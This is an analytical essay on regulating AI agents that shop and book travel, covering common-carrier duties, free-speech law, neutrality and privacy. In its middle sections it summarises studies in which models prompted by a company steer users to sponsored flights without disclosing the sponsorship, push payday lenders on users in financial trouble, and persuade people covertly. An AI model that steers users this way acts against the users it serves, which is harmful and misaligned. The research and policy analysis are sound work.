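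France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, advised the country to make full use of existing rules before writing new ones for AI agents. Most of the businesses and institutions it consulted wanted a stable framework, partly because lawmakers write rules more slowly than AI companies change their products. Where existing rules fall short, the authority prefers to start with soft law, such as guidelines and codes of conduct that are not directly enforceable. It thinks any binding new rules should come from the EU.

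The authority also wants competition regulators to closely watch large technology companies' investments in competing agent developers, whether people can really choose an agent other than the built-in one, and the criteria agents use to select and rank services. It asks consumer regulators to make sure people can compare offers, and government technical experts to run pilot studies of agents. It says companies should let other firms' agents work with their services, let users take their data to a new agent, and develop shopping standards openly so that no dominant company controls them. For marketplaces that distribute AI models, it suggests that the EU might guarantee developers access and fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory visibility.

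This order of work is reasonable in a market where few people yet buy through agents. But it depends on regulators doing the monitoring, because the authority expects the risks could emerge quickly.

### When the government can compel carriage

Opponents in the US also have a First Amendment argument, which does not depend on how well the market works. The amendment stops the government from forcing people to speak as well as from silencing them. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. Agents fall somewhere between newspapers and telephone companies, which must connect calls even from people they dislike, though few people would say this forces the companies to speak.

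Cable television was an earlier in-between case. A 1992 law required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court agreed that cable companies exercise free speech when they choose channels. But the law applied regardless of what the stations broadcast, so the Court used intermediate scrutiny, which required the government to show that the law served an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and did not burden much more speech than necessary.

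The Court gave weight to the cable company's control of the wire into the home, which let it cut off any channel. But it sent the case back for more evidence that local stations were in danger. In 1997 it upheld the law by five votes to four. By then the evidence showed that cable companies were still carrying 99.8% of the programming they had carried before the law.

*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) concerned law schools that restricted military recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. Congress had passed a law denying their universities federal funding unless the military received the same access as other employers. The Court unanimously upheld it. The Court acknowledged that the schools would have to send some emails on the recruiters' behalf, but found that hosting a job interview did not express the school's own opinion and that the schools remained free to criticise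 the military.

Justice Clarence Thomas went further in 2021, in a concurring opinion in a case about Donald Trump's Twitter account. He suggested that some digital platforms are similar enough to common carriers for legislatures to require them to serve everyone. He was not persuaded by the argument that people can go elsewhere, since travellers could always have swum the Charles River to avoid a toll bridge. He thought the test was whether the alternatives were comparable, so Ruth's choice among several good agents would matter a great deal. Thomas wrote only for himself, and the opinion does not bind other courts.

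*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the most important case for agents. Florida and Texas had restricted large social networks' freedom to remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority explained that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own content rules, as Facebook does in its main feed. Texas could not override those choices to produce what it considered a better balance of opinions.

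The majority left open two questions that bear directly on Ruth's trip. It suggested that passing on direct messages might involve less editorial choice than arranging a feed, so the law could treat the two differently. It also did not decide how to treat a feed that responds only to what users do and applies none of the company's own standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the majority, wondered whether a company is still expressing itself if it lets an AI model decide what counts as hateful.

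### Whether an agent's choices are speech

FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), which EFF, the Cato Institute and two other groups joined, argues that a model's design and output are both protected. The groups filed it in June in support of Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon over limits on military use of its model Claude. They reason that people at Anthropic chose Claude's training data and wrote the principles it learns from, so its answers and refusals carry out human editorial decisions. On this view, the government cannot remove a model's safeguards, just as it cannot tell a newspaper what to print. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) makes a similar case for chatbots, relying on *Moody* and on a 2011 decision that protected violent video games.

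Courts have given this argument some support. The brief quotes a 2025 decision in which a federal appeals court compared algorithms that follow human editorial directions to traditional media. But the court left in force most of the disputed law, which restricts addictive feeds for children in California. Earlier that year, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

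Anthropic won its case in August 2026. The judge dismissed the government's "empty invocation of national security" and found that it had illegally punished the company (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Guariglia's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) describes the ruling as one about retaliation for protected speech. The government may not punish a company for criticising it, whether or not the company's software is itself protected, so the ruling does little to settle whether a list of hotels is speech.

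The brief's argument is persuasive for Claude's refusal to help with mass surveillance, because Anthropic has explained the values behind it. It is less persuasive for Ruth's shortlist, because her agent is supposed to apply her standards, which brings it close to the kind of feed whose status *Moody* left undecided. A provider that claims a right to rank hotels by its own opinions also admits that it does not simply follow hers. Its claim to be an editor therefore weakens as its agent serves the user better.

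Some of what an agent does is hardly speech. Paying for a room, for example, is a transaction, and the government routinely regulates transactions. A recommendation that earns a commission resembles advertising, which has less constitutional protection than other speech and none if it is misleading.

### Three duties, three questions

Reid thinks arguments about common carriage go wrong because people treat three questions as one: who counts as a carrier, which rules carriers must follow, and whether the First Amendment allows those rules. Before *Moody*, a judge on one federal appeals court used common-carrier law to defend the Texas statute. Another appeals court held that social networks "aren't common carriers" because they exercise editorial judgment. Calling agent providers carriers would not settle the free-speech question, and some duties can apply without that label.

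Of the common-carrier duties, confidentiality depends least on carrier status. Congress protected video rental records in 1988 without classifying video shops as carriers, and it could impose a similar duty on any company whose AI agent reads private accounts. The rule could follow section 222 of the Communications Act, which limits how telephone companies use customer records. It would not require the provider to say anything or change its recommendations.

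Free-speech law still affects how a confidentiality law should be written. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped companies from using pharmacy records to market drugs but left the records available for many other purposes. The Court suggested that Vermont would have had a better case if it had allowed disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances. In 1999 an appeals court threw out FCC rules under Section 222 that required telephone companies to get customers' consent before using their records for marketing, but ten years later another court upheld a Section 222 rule that required consent for sharing records with outside marketing partners. A confidentiality law for agents would therefore be safer if it restricted every unnecessary use of Ruth's mail instead of singling out advertising.

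A duty of non-interference is fairly easy to defend when the user supplies the words. A law could treat the provider as a carrier only when it delivers those words, much as a telephone company owed equal service only to the classes of customer it undertook to serve. If Ruth dictates a note to Daniel, he will not mistake it for the provider's opinion, and *FAIR* suggests that the government can require the provider to deliver it. If she asks the agent to write the note, the duty would make the provider's own system compose it, which gives the provider a stronger free-speech claim, especially if it objects to the content.

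A duty to treat hotels neutrally would be hard to draft and to defend in court. A law based on *Turner* would probably have to be limited to providers that control access to many users, so lawmakers would have to decide how much control is enough. A rule against ranking hotels for the provider's "own reasons" would be hard to write clearly, because quality, safety and price could all count as such reasons. The rule would also have to survive a challenge under *Moody*, and a requirement to give hotels a fair or balanced share of recommendations looks much like the balance that Texas wanted to impose on social networks.

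A narrower ban on payments and ownership ties has a better chance in court. It would apply regardless of what the agent says about a hotel, and its purpose would be fair dealing. But *Turner* required real evidence of harm, and Congress had studied cable television for years before it acted. Agents still send shopping sites so little traffic that lawmakers would have trouble assembling a similar record now.

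Disclosure rules are safer still. The Supreme Court has allowed the government to require plain factual statements in advertising to prevent deception, so a rule requiring a label such as "this hotel pays us 10%" would probably be upheld. Srinivasan's "assistant neutrality" leaves ranking alone and relies partly on disclosure, so it would also be easier to defend in court.

### How supporters of duties reply

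Supporters of carrier duties can answer that existing law works too slowly to help a small business. The European Commission opened its case over Google's favourable treatment of its own shopping service in 2010 and fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. A small hotel could close long before such a case ended. Disclosure law is faster, but it helps only users who read the disclosures and have a better agent to switch to.

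Supporters of carrier duties also dispute the constitutional argument. Reid, who disagrees with much of this work, describes the legal scholar Genevieve Lakier's case that American lawmakers have long used ordinary legislation to limit gatekeepers' power over speech. The law professor Eugene Volokh uses common carriage much as Candeub does, but his version supports duties to host people's posts much more than duties to recommend them, and the same distinction applies to agents. Candeub's exchange of duties for legal protection could make neutrality easier to defend if it were truly voluntary, because a provider that wanted to rank hotels its own way could refuse the deal.

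The duty of loyalty can be defended separately against the free-speech objection. Financial advisers and estate agents also work through speech, and the law still forbids them to recommend something in return for a secret payment. A provider that offers to act for Ruth has accepted a job, and the law can enforce the terms of that job without dictating the provider's opinions of hotels.

In Europe this argument would mostly be about policy. The European Convention on Human Rights protects expression, including by companies, but allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society, for example to protect other people's rights. EU law also protects the freedom to run a business, which courts weigh against public interests. The Digital Markets Act already forbids the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings and requires them to rank on fair and non-discriminatory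 conditions. The existing law that the Autorité de la concurrence recommends therefore includes a form of neutrality that American lawmakers might be unable to impose.

Those rules may miss some of the most popular agents. ICLE points out that the Digital Markets Act covers AI built into a designated platform's services, but may not cover a separate product such as ChatGPT, however many people use it. ICLE concludes that regulators should not add more duties for the older companies. The same gap also supports extending the ranking rule to large independent agents. That would be a much smaller legal step in Europe than creating such a rule would be in the US.

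## Whether an agent can be neutral when its job is to choose

Ruth's agent has to prefer some hotels to others to be of any use to her, whereas a telegraph clerk had no reason to prefer one message to another. American law has mostly avoided the question of how such a choice could be neutral, because it puts carrier duties only on companies that carry information, not on those that process it.

### Carrying and processing

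Federal law distinguishes telecommunications from information services. "Telecommunications" means sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content of the information as sent and received". A company that offers this to the public for a fee is a common carrier, but only for that part of its business. An "information service" lets users generate, store, process or retrieve information, among other things, via telecommunications. A company that offers only information services is not a common carrier.

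The distinction comes from *Computer II*, a 1980 FCC decision. The FCC called plain transmission, such as a telephone call, a "basic" service, and anything beyond it an "enhanced" service. A service that let customers interact with information stored on a computer was enhanced even if it did not change the information. Congress wrote much the same division into the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

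The fight over net neutrality was largely about whether broadband is a telecommunications service or an information service. For almost twenty years the FCC treated it as an information service. The agency reclassified it as telecommunications in 2015 so that it could stop internet providers from favouring some traffic, then reversed itself in 2018 and again in 2024. Courts had upheld both classifications because they deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, interpreted the definitions itself in *In re MCP No. 185* and struck down the 2024 rules. State net neutrality laws remain in effect, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*.

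The Sixth Circuit reasoned that broadband customers buy the ability to retrieve information that someone else has stored, such as a film on Netflix's servers. The FCC objected that a telephone caller also retrieves information, from the person at the other end. The court answered that "retrieving" in the statute refers to data stored on a computer, whereas callers create information by speaking and the telephone company only transmits it. Voicemail stores data, but the court considered it an extra that does not change what telephone service mainly is.

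This reading is debatable for broadband, since an internet provider normally delivers the film without altering it. For agents, the result would probably be the same under either side's reading. The FCC itself had classified companies such as Amazon and Google as information services, partly because they transform and process information with "machine learning capabilities", and the court noted that everyone agreed on this.

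Nearly everything Ruth's agent does is processing. It retrieves stored mail to find her dates, compares hotels, and composes a message to Daniel. The exception is a message she dictates, because she chooses the words and the recipient and the agent changes nothing. Even then, an email service and an internet provider carry the message, and a court would probably treat the sending as a minor part of a larger product, much as the Sixth Circuit treated voicemail. So the FCC could hardly impose carrier duties on agent providers under the present Act, and Congress would have to pass a new law.

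### Who counts as a common carrier

State courts have older tests. One is whether a business offers to carry for everybody. In a brief supporting Google, the technology policy group TechFreedom (2025) quotes an 1872 California statute that covers anyone who "offers to the public to carry persons, property, or messages", except telegraphic messages. Another test is how much the public depends on a business. It comes from *Munn v. Illinois*, in which the Supreme Court in the 1870s let Illinois cap the prices of Chicago's grain warehouses because they were "affected with a public interest".

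In June 2021 Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, asked a state court to declare Google Search a common carrier, complaining that Google favoured its own products in the results. A judge refused to dismiss the case the next year, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit* (2022). But the state lost in August 2025. MLex's *Google not a common carrier, Ohio state court judge rules* (2025) reports that the trial judge distinguished Google from a carrier because it selects what users will see at every stage, while a carrier does not select what it carries. An appeals court agreed on 8 June 2026.

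The appeals court's opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026), divides a search into two parts. In the first, Google receives the user's own words, and the court was willing to assume that Google might have a duty to transmit them fairly. In the second, Google sends back a page that it has compiled from its own index with its own ranking. The court wrote that "[t]raditional common carriers do not create the cargo they transport."

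The court also held that Google does not offer to serve the public "indifferently", meaning on equal terms. This holding is less convincing, because Google Search answers almost anyone. The court's main difficulty was with the remedy. Judges who supervise carriers compare prices with services, but search is free to users, so there is no price to review. That reasoning would give less protection to the many agent providers that charge a monthly fee.

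On market power, the court accepted that Google greatly influences what people read. But it held that although *Munn* lets legislatures regulate such businesses, it does not let judges declare a company a carrier when it carries nothing. The court suggested that the state's concerns might justify narrow laws on transparency or proven harms. The law professor Eric Goldman, a longstanding critic of such lawsuits, praises the ruling in *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)* (2026) and wonders whether a second round of lawsuits will concern AI outputs. He also points out that the court's remarks on free speech would restrict the legislature it deferred to.

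Ohio's distinction between the outward and return legs fits Ruth's trip well. A dictated message and an order to book a named hotel at a named price both travel outward. The shortlist comes back on the return leg and is the provider's own product. The hotels left off the shortlist complain only about the shortlist, so a court that followed Ohio would reject their claim however large the provider was.

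Even if the provider were a carrier, the hotels would have another problem. The Republican National Committee (RNC) accused Google of marking its emails to Gmail users as spam for part of every month between February and September 2022. In *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, doubted that California's carrier statute covered email. It held that the claim would fail even if the statute applied, because filtering was a service Google provided to Gmail's users, and the RNC was not one of them. The decision does not bind later courts, but a hotel left off Ruth's list would be in much the same position as the RNC.

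At the hearing in that case, the RNC's lawyer conceded that a carrier may filter out harmful material. Judge Michelle Friedland replied that "spam is kind of in the eye of the beholder", as Courthouse News reported. Lawmakers who wanted agents to be neutral would face the same difficulty when agents choose hotels, and would have to define a neutral choice.

### Four meanings of neutrality

Neutrality could mean at least four things for an agent that chooses:

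1. *Equal treatment.* Every hotel that meets the user's conditions has the same chance of being recommended.
2. *No payment for placement.* A hotel cannot improve its chances by paying.
3. *No self-preferencing.* The provider gives no advantage to its own products or those of its affiliates.
4. *The same answer whoever profits.* The recommendation would stay the same if the provider's financial interests changed.

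Suppose four hotels near Ruth's meeting satisfy her conditions and are equally comfortable. The $170 hotel has no connection with the provider. The $180 hotel belongs to a chain that buys the provider's business software. The $185 hotel sells its rooms through a booking site the provider owns. The $190 hotel pays the provider a 10% commission and is the most famous of the four. The table compares six ways the agent could choose.

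| How the agent chooses | Ruth pays per night | Equal treatment | No payment for placement | No self-preferencing | Same answer whoever profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws lots | $181.25 on average | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Picks the cheapest | $170 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Favours the software customer | $180 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Favours the provider's booking site | $185 | No | Yes | No | No |
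| Favours the hotel that pays commission | $190 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Favours the most famous hotel | $190 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only drawing lots satisfies all four definitions, and on average it costs Ruth $11.25 a night more than picking the cheapest hotel. Strict equal treatment is a poor standard for an agent because it forbids the kind of choice Ruth wants. A looser version would require only that the agent apply the same criteria to every hotel. This would allow the agent to pick the cheapest hotel, but also the one that pays the highest commission, as long as every hotel could make an offer. Telegraph law had less of this problem, because a company that charged everyone the same had few other ways to favour a customer.

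The bans on payment and self-preferencing are the easiest to enforce, but neither would stop the provider from rewarding its software customer. The last definition covers that case and interests nobody thought to list, such as a licensing deal or a commercial quarrel. It also lets the agent reject hotels because they are noisy or expensive. Of the four, it best describes a neutral chooser, but it is the hardest to enforce because someone has to work out what the agent would have recommended if the money had gone elsewhere.

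In the last two rows, Ruth gets the same room at the same price and the provider earns the same $19. One agent chose the hotel for the commission, which is steering. The other would have chosen it without a commission because its model is biased toward famous names. Ruth cannot tell from her booking which happened. A duty of loyalty would require the provider to care about both, since both cost her $20 a night, but a duty of neutrality in the fourth sense would prohibit only the steering.

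So an agent choosing a hotel cannot be neutral between hotels, but it can ignore which ones pay its provider. Researchers have studied how far today's agents meet that standard by recording which sources agents use, by telling models to favour a sponsor, and by looking for biases that models show without being told to.

### Which sources agents use

From 20 to 30 May 2026, France's Autorité de la concurrence put 550 questions to ChatGPT and Gemini. An AI model drafted the questions and staff reviewed them. The 350 opening questions were of the kind a shopper might ask, with 100 each on electronics, household appliances and transport, and 50 on hotels and other lodging. The other 200 were follow-ups that asked for the prices of the electronics and appliances at French shops. The authority required both systems to search the web and recorded the pages they consulted.

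ChatGPT almost always ran four searches, often in English even though the question was in French, while Gemini averaged 2.8 searches for an opening question and more than six for a follow-up. ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 87% of the opening questions but almost never cited it, so a user who checked the links under an answer would have missed one of its main sources. This is a weakness in proposals, such as Srinivasan's, that rely on assistants naming their sources.

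Answers about hotels cited the widest variety of websites. By the authority's count, ChatGPT cited 152 different websites across 50 hotel questions and Gemini cited 276, compared with only 42 and 112 across 100 transport questions. This is mildly encouraging for small hotels, though a website can be cited without any particular hotel reaching the shortlist.

Gemini consulted YouTube, which Google owns, more than any other site for opening questions. It consulted YouTube for 68 questions, while ChatGPT did so for 30. This pattern could reflect self-preferencing, but YouTube also has many product reviews, and Gemini's searches may have found more of them. The authority did not vary who owned a site or who paid whom, so its experiment could not separate steering from other causes.

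The authority warns that the results have no statistical significance and should not count as findings. It tested the systems through their developer interfaces, and notes that they may behave differently in their phone apps. Gemini's website, for example, seems to include more Google services. The method may also soon be out of date, because agents are beginning to receive catalogues directly from shops and may no longer need to search the web for products.

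The authority based its method on ImpactIA, a study that PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital platforms, conducted with Arcep. ImpactIA examined whether AI companies' partnerships with media organisations affected which outlets their services cited on current affairs. It also examined whether the services' links led to real pages and whether the sources supported the answers.

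A difference in citations between partners and other outlets would be hard to interpret. A company that licenses a newspaper's articles may cite them more often because its system can read them in full while a rival newspaper blocks it, even if the contract promised no extra visibility. A better comparison would be between the partner and outlets that are equally easy to read, before and after the deal. Arcep finds that AI services show few sources per answer and that their criteria for selecting sources remain largely opaque, but it describes the influence of partnerships on agents' choices of services only as a possibility.

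### Telling a model to favour a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how a conflict of interest affected 23 models acting as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before the user writes anything, encouraged the model to favour certain airlines that paid commission but did not order it to. When the user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one at little more than half the price. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the result.

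Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. An agent that learned from Ruth's mail that her employer was paying might therefore be more likely to recommend the $190 hotel to her than to a student.

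In a second experiment, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor, but every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. When models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average, and the price about 21% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, so a rule against lying would not have caught any of this behavior.

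When Wu and colleagues varied the commission between 1%, 10% and 20%, the effect on recommendations was inconsistent, so the models did not appear to be calculating the company's profit. Most did respond to how much the price mattered to the user. A mild suggestion from the company was apparently enough to influence recommendations, regardless of the commission. Instructions to put the customer first worked on many models, but they usually made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend sponsored flights more often, with rates often above 90%. A provider therefore cannot assume that telling a model to be neutral will make it neutral.

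In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models chose the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models chose it 53% of the time. In another test, both OpenAI models followed instructions to promote payday lenders in all 200 conversations with users in financial trouble.

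Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table before a recommendation, the sponsored rate fell to 1% for the downloadable models and zero for OpenAI's. Ruth could do the same, if she thought of it. But the researchers gave each model exactly two flights, so the cheaper one was always there to compare. A table would omit any hotel the agent never looked up, and Ruth would have no chance to ask for a table if the agent booked without consulting her.

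Their replication also gives reason to be careful with all such percentages. The original results implied that the sponsored flight would win about 65% of the time. In the first replication attempt, it seemed to win only 4.7% of the time, because the model grading the answers ran out of space before giving a verdict.

Those experiments measured what models recommend, whereas *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people choose. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one to keep from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. They secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

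| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Placed near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Placed first by a chatbot, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

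Placement by the chatbot made little difference compared with search, but persuasion made a large difference. A neutrality rule that covered only the order of Ruth's shortlist would therefore miss how the agent describes each hotel, which is the more powerful technique. Labels did not help much. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, even though the chatbot's users were also warned. Disclosure rules are among the most likely to survive a free-speech challenge in the US, but on this evidence they may be among the less effective.

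Participants in Salvi and colleagues' study could exchange their book for a $1 bonus, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. A provider could cite this as evidence that people were happy with what they got. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the others and no more expensive. A hotel that pays 10% for a recommendation may do so because it would lose the booking on its merits. Ruth might also resist persuasion more when the wrong choice costs her $20 a night.

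These three studies show that a provider could steer users with a few words in a system prompt, and that most users would not notice. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so the studies are not evidence that OpenAI, Google or any other provider does this in its own products.

### Biases that nobody paid for

An agent that buys for its user has to read the shop's page, and models read such pages in odd ways. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomised the positions, prices, ratings and badges, and showed nearly 4,000 of these pages to each of three models. They asked the models to make a purchase without telling them to favour any seller.

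All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. Claude bought one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top had roughly the same effect as halving its price. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The bias also remained when they received a plain ranked list instead of a web page, so it would probably persist when agents take catalogues directly from shops.

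To separate the effects, Allouah and colleagues gave each product a score based on its position, badges, price, rating and number of reviews. The chance that a model buys a product is e raised to that product's score, divided by the sum of e raised to the score of each of the eight products. For Claude, a "Sponsored" badge lowered the score by 0.135, which would reduce a 10% chance of purchase to 8.9%. The shop's "Overall Pick" badge raised the score by 1.06, which would increase a 10% chance to 24.3%. The badges affected the other two models' choices in the same directions.

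The models thus discounted a shop's advertising but relied on its endorsements, so a shop can use endorsements to steer an agent without the provider's involvement. Sellers can also steer agents by changing their product descriptions. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was shopping. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but a few added more than 20 points.

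*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents acting for customers dealt with agents acting for businesses. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, and in some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time. The order of businesses in search results usually mattered less, although one small model, Qwen3-4B, picked the third of three identical restaurants 57.1% of the time. New York's telegraph act made first come, first served the rule of fairness for messages. For Ruth, the same rule would mean that a hotel with fast software beats a better hotel that takes a minute to reply.

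Fame can also help a seller. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial models to recommend skincare products. When all the products had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands every time. That advantage vanished when a competitor's rating was higher by less than a tenth of a star. Marketing language that appealed to authority, including invented clinical evidence, also overcame the advantage, and had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 of a star. The bias toward famous names therefore seems to work mostly as a tie-breaker, which would still matter to an independent hotel in a city with dozens of similar ones.

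These three studies show biases in models and ways for shops and sellers to exploit them, but none involves steering by a provider. Most of the models date from 2025, and the details may not hold for later ones. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and sales in the mock shop shifted between products although nothing in the shop had changed.

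That instability makes bias harder to distinguish from steering. Suppose a provider has two versions of its model that are equally good for users, but one prefers hotels that pay commission. If the provider compares their revenue and releases the more profitable one, nobody has told the agent to favour anyone, and an inspector who read its instructions would find nothing wrong. Yet the agent would have given Ruth a different answer if different hotels had paid. A neutrality rule would have to cover how a provider trains and selects its models as well as what it tells them, for example by keeping commission data away from the staff who make those decisions.

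## Confidentiality of what an agent sees

Ruth's agent needs to know a good deal about her to choose a good hotel, and most of what it learns passes through its provider's servers. The law lets a telephone company use similar knowledge for little beyond running its service. Ruth has no equivalent protection and depends on her provider's promises, a 1986 statute written with email in mind, and the constitutional limits on police searches. Daniel, whose messages the agent also reads, has even less protection.

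### What providers permit themselves to do

Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the consumer terms, help pages and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as of 23 February 2026. He did not audit any systems, so his comparison covers what the companies reserve the right to do with conversations.

The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok train on consumers' conversations unless the user objects, and DeepSeek permits training without making the default clear. Users who opt out lose more at some companies than at others. A ChatGPT user who opts out keeps her full chat history, but if she turns off the equivalent setting in Gemini, Google also stops saving most new chats to her history. If a user agrees to training, Anthropic keeps her conversations for up to five years instead of 30 days, unless she deletes them. Even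 after a user opts out, OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok, may train on a whole conversation if she presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, as Ruth might do simply because she liked the hotel.

The chance that a future model will repeat Daniel's hospital appointment to a stranger is probably small. Christakis cites researchers who got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of a Harry Potter novel, but they prompted it with sentences from a famous book. A stranger would rarely know the words that come just before a private remark in someone else's mail.

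A more likely problem is that an employee or contractor will read the conversation. All five companies allow staff to review some conversations, for purposes such as safety, investigating misuse and improving the model. Google is the most candid and warns Gemini users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. It disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account but keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes her copy. When Anthropic's safety software flags a conversation, the company keeps it for up to two years and keeps the software's scores for up to seven. Removing Ruth's name gives her limited protection if the conversation still mentions a colleague called Daniel, his hospital and a meeting in Lyon. Users generally can't find out whether anyone reviewed a particular conversation.

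When OpenAI began testing advertisements in the US on 9 February, it could select them using the past chats and stored memories of users on the Free and Go plans, unless those users changed a setting. OpenAI gave advertisers only aggregate figures, not anyone's conversations. But it did use the conversations for a purpose other than answering the user. Section 222 of the Communications Act would not let a telephone company make a comparable use of call records without the customer's approval.

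All five companies promise not to sell personal data. Christakis considers these promises genuine but points out that users still can't tell which contractors and related services can see a conversation. A contractor that hosts data must normally follow the AI company's instructions, but a connected service may use what it receives for its own purposes. Gemini can exchange data with Gmail, Maps, Photos and YouTube. Google tells users that it creates insights "about you, your relationships, and the people and things in your world", and those people include Daniel, even if he has never used Gemini.

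These terms can change quickly. Anthropic did not train on consumers' chats by default until September 2025. Sam Altman called advertising "a last resort" in May 2024, and OpenAI was testing it less than two years later. Christakis's comparison also leaves out agents, so it does not cover commitments such as Meta's promise to keep Muse's conversations out of its advertising systems.

Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health. It would rule out training and advertising, shorten storage and allow staff to read a conversation only in exceptional, documented cases. This would suit someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom, but it would do less for Ruth, whose agent comes across her doctor's reminder and Daniel's appointment while looking for travel dates. She would not know in advance that she needed the protection, so an agent that reads mail would have to apply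 similar limits to the whole mailbox.

### A 1986 law for stored messages

The main American statute on stored messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers two kinds of provider. An *electronic communication service* lets people send or receive messages, as an email company does. A *remote computing service* stores or processes data for the public on its computers, as a firm might have done in 1986 with a hospital's files. With some exceptions, neither may disclose the contents of customers' communications to outsiders, and the government needs a warrant or other legal authority to demand them.

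An agent provider seems to do both, since it receives Ruth's requests, sends her replies and processes her data. Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that AI companies belong to one or both categories and that prompts and responses are "contents" that police need a warrant to obtain. She argues that a request typed to software still counts as communication, because courts have for over twenty years treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though only a computer answers. Courts have also counted search terms and information entered in web forms as contents.

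Federal investigators seem to agree. When they sought a warrant for ChatGPT conversations, their application cited the parts of the Act that cover both kinds of provider. Pfefferkorn admits that the investigator who wrote the application may have copied a template for email. But the FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI, and OpenAI's policy is to demand a warrant or its equivalent before handing over what users wrote.

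Her argument is persuasive for Ruth's instructions and the agent's answers, but less certain for the log of what the agent did, such as which sites it opened and when it paid. The Act protects contents more strongly than other records, and courts have sometimes disagreed about whether a web address counts as contents. A log showing that Ruth's agent opened a cancer clinic's booking page would reveal a good deal even if a court classed it as a record.

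The two categories matter because the Act's text lets the government obtain some stored contents, including much of what remote computing services hold, without a warrant. A federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution still requires a warrant for email, and large technology companies have generally insisted on one since. xAI's policy is vaguer than OpenAI's and mentions subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants.

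The Act restrains the provider much less. It restricts when a provider can share the contents of messages with others, but does not stop it from reading or analysing what is on its own servers. It also lets a provider disclose a message if either the sender or a recipient consents, so Ruth could let the provider disclose Daniel's email without asking him.

A company that makes wide use of its customers' messages may even lose the Act's protection for them. The Act covers what a remote computing service holds only if the company has no authority to look at it for purposes other than storage and processing. In 2024 a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta could not use the Act to resist a subpoena for a murder victim's messages, partly because both companies could use messages for their own business. The state's supreme court agreed to review the decision. Under the appeals court's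 reasoning, a provider that trained on Ruth's mail would also make it easier for outsiders to demand that mail.

### Warrants for everyone who typed a prompt

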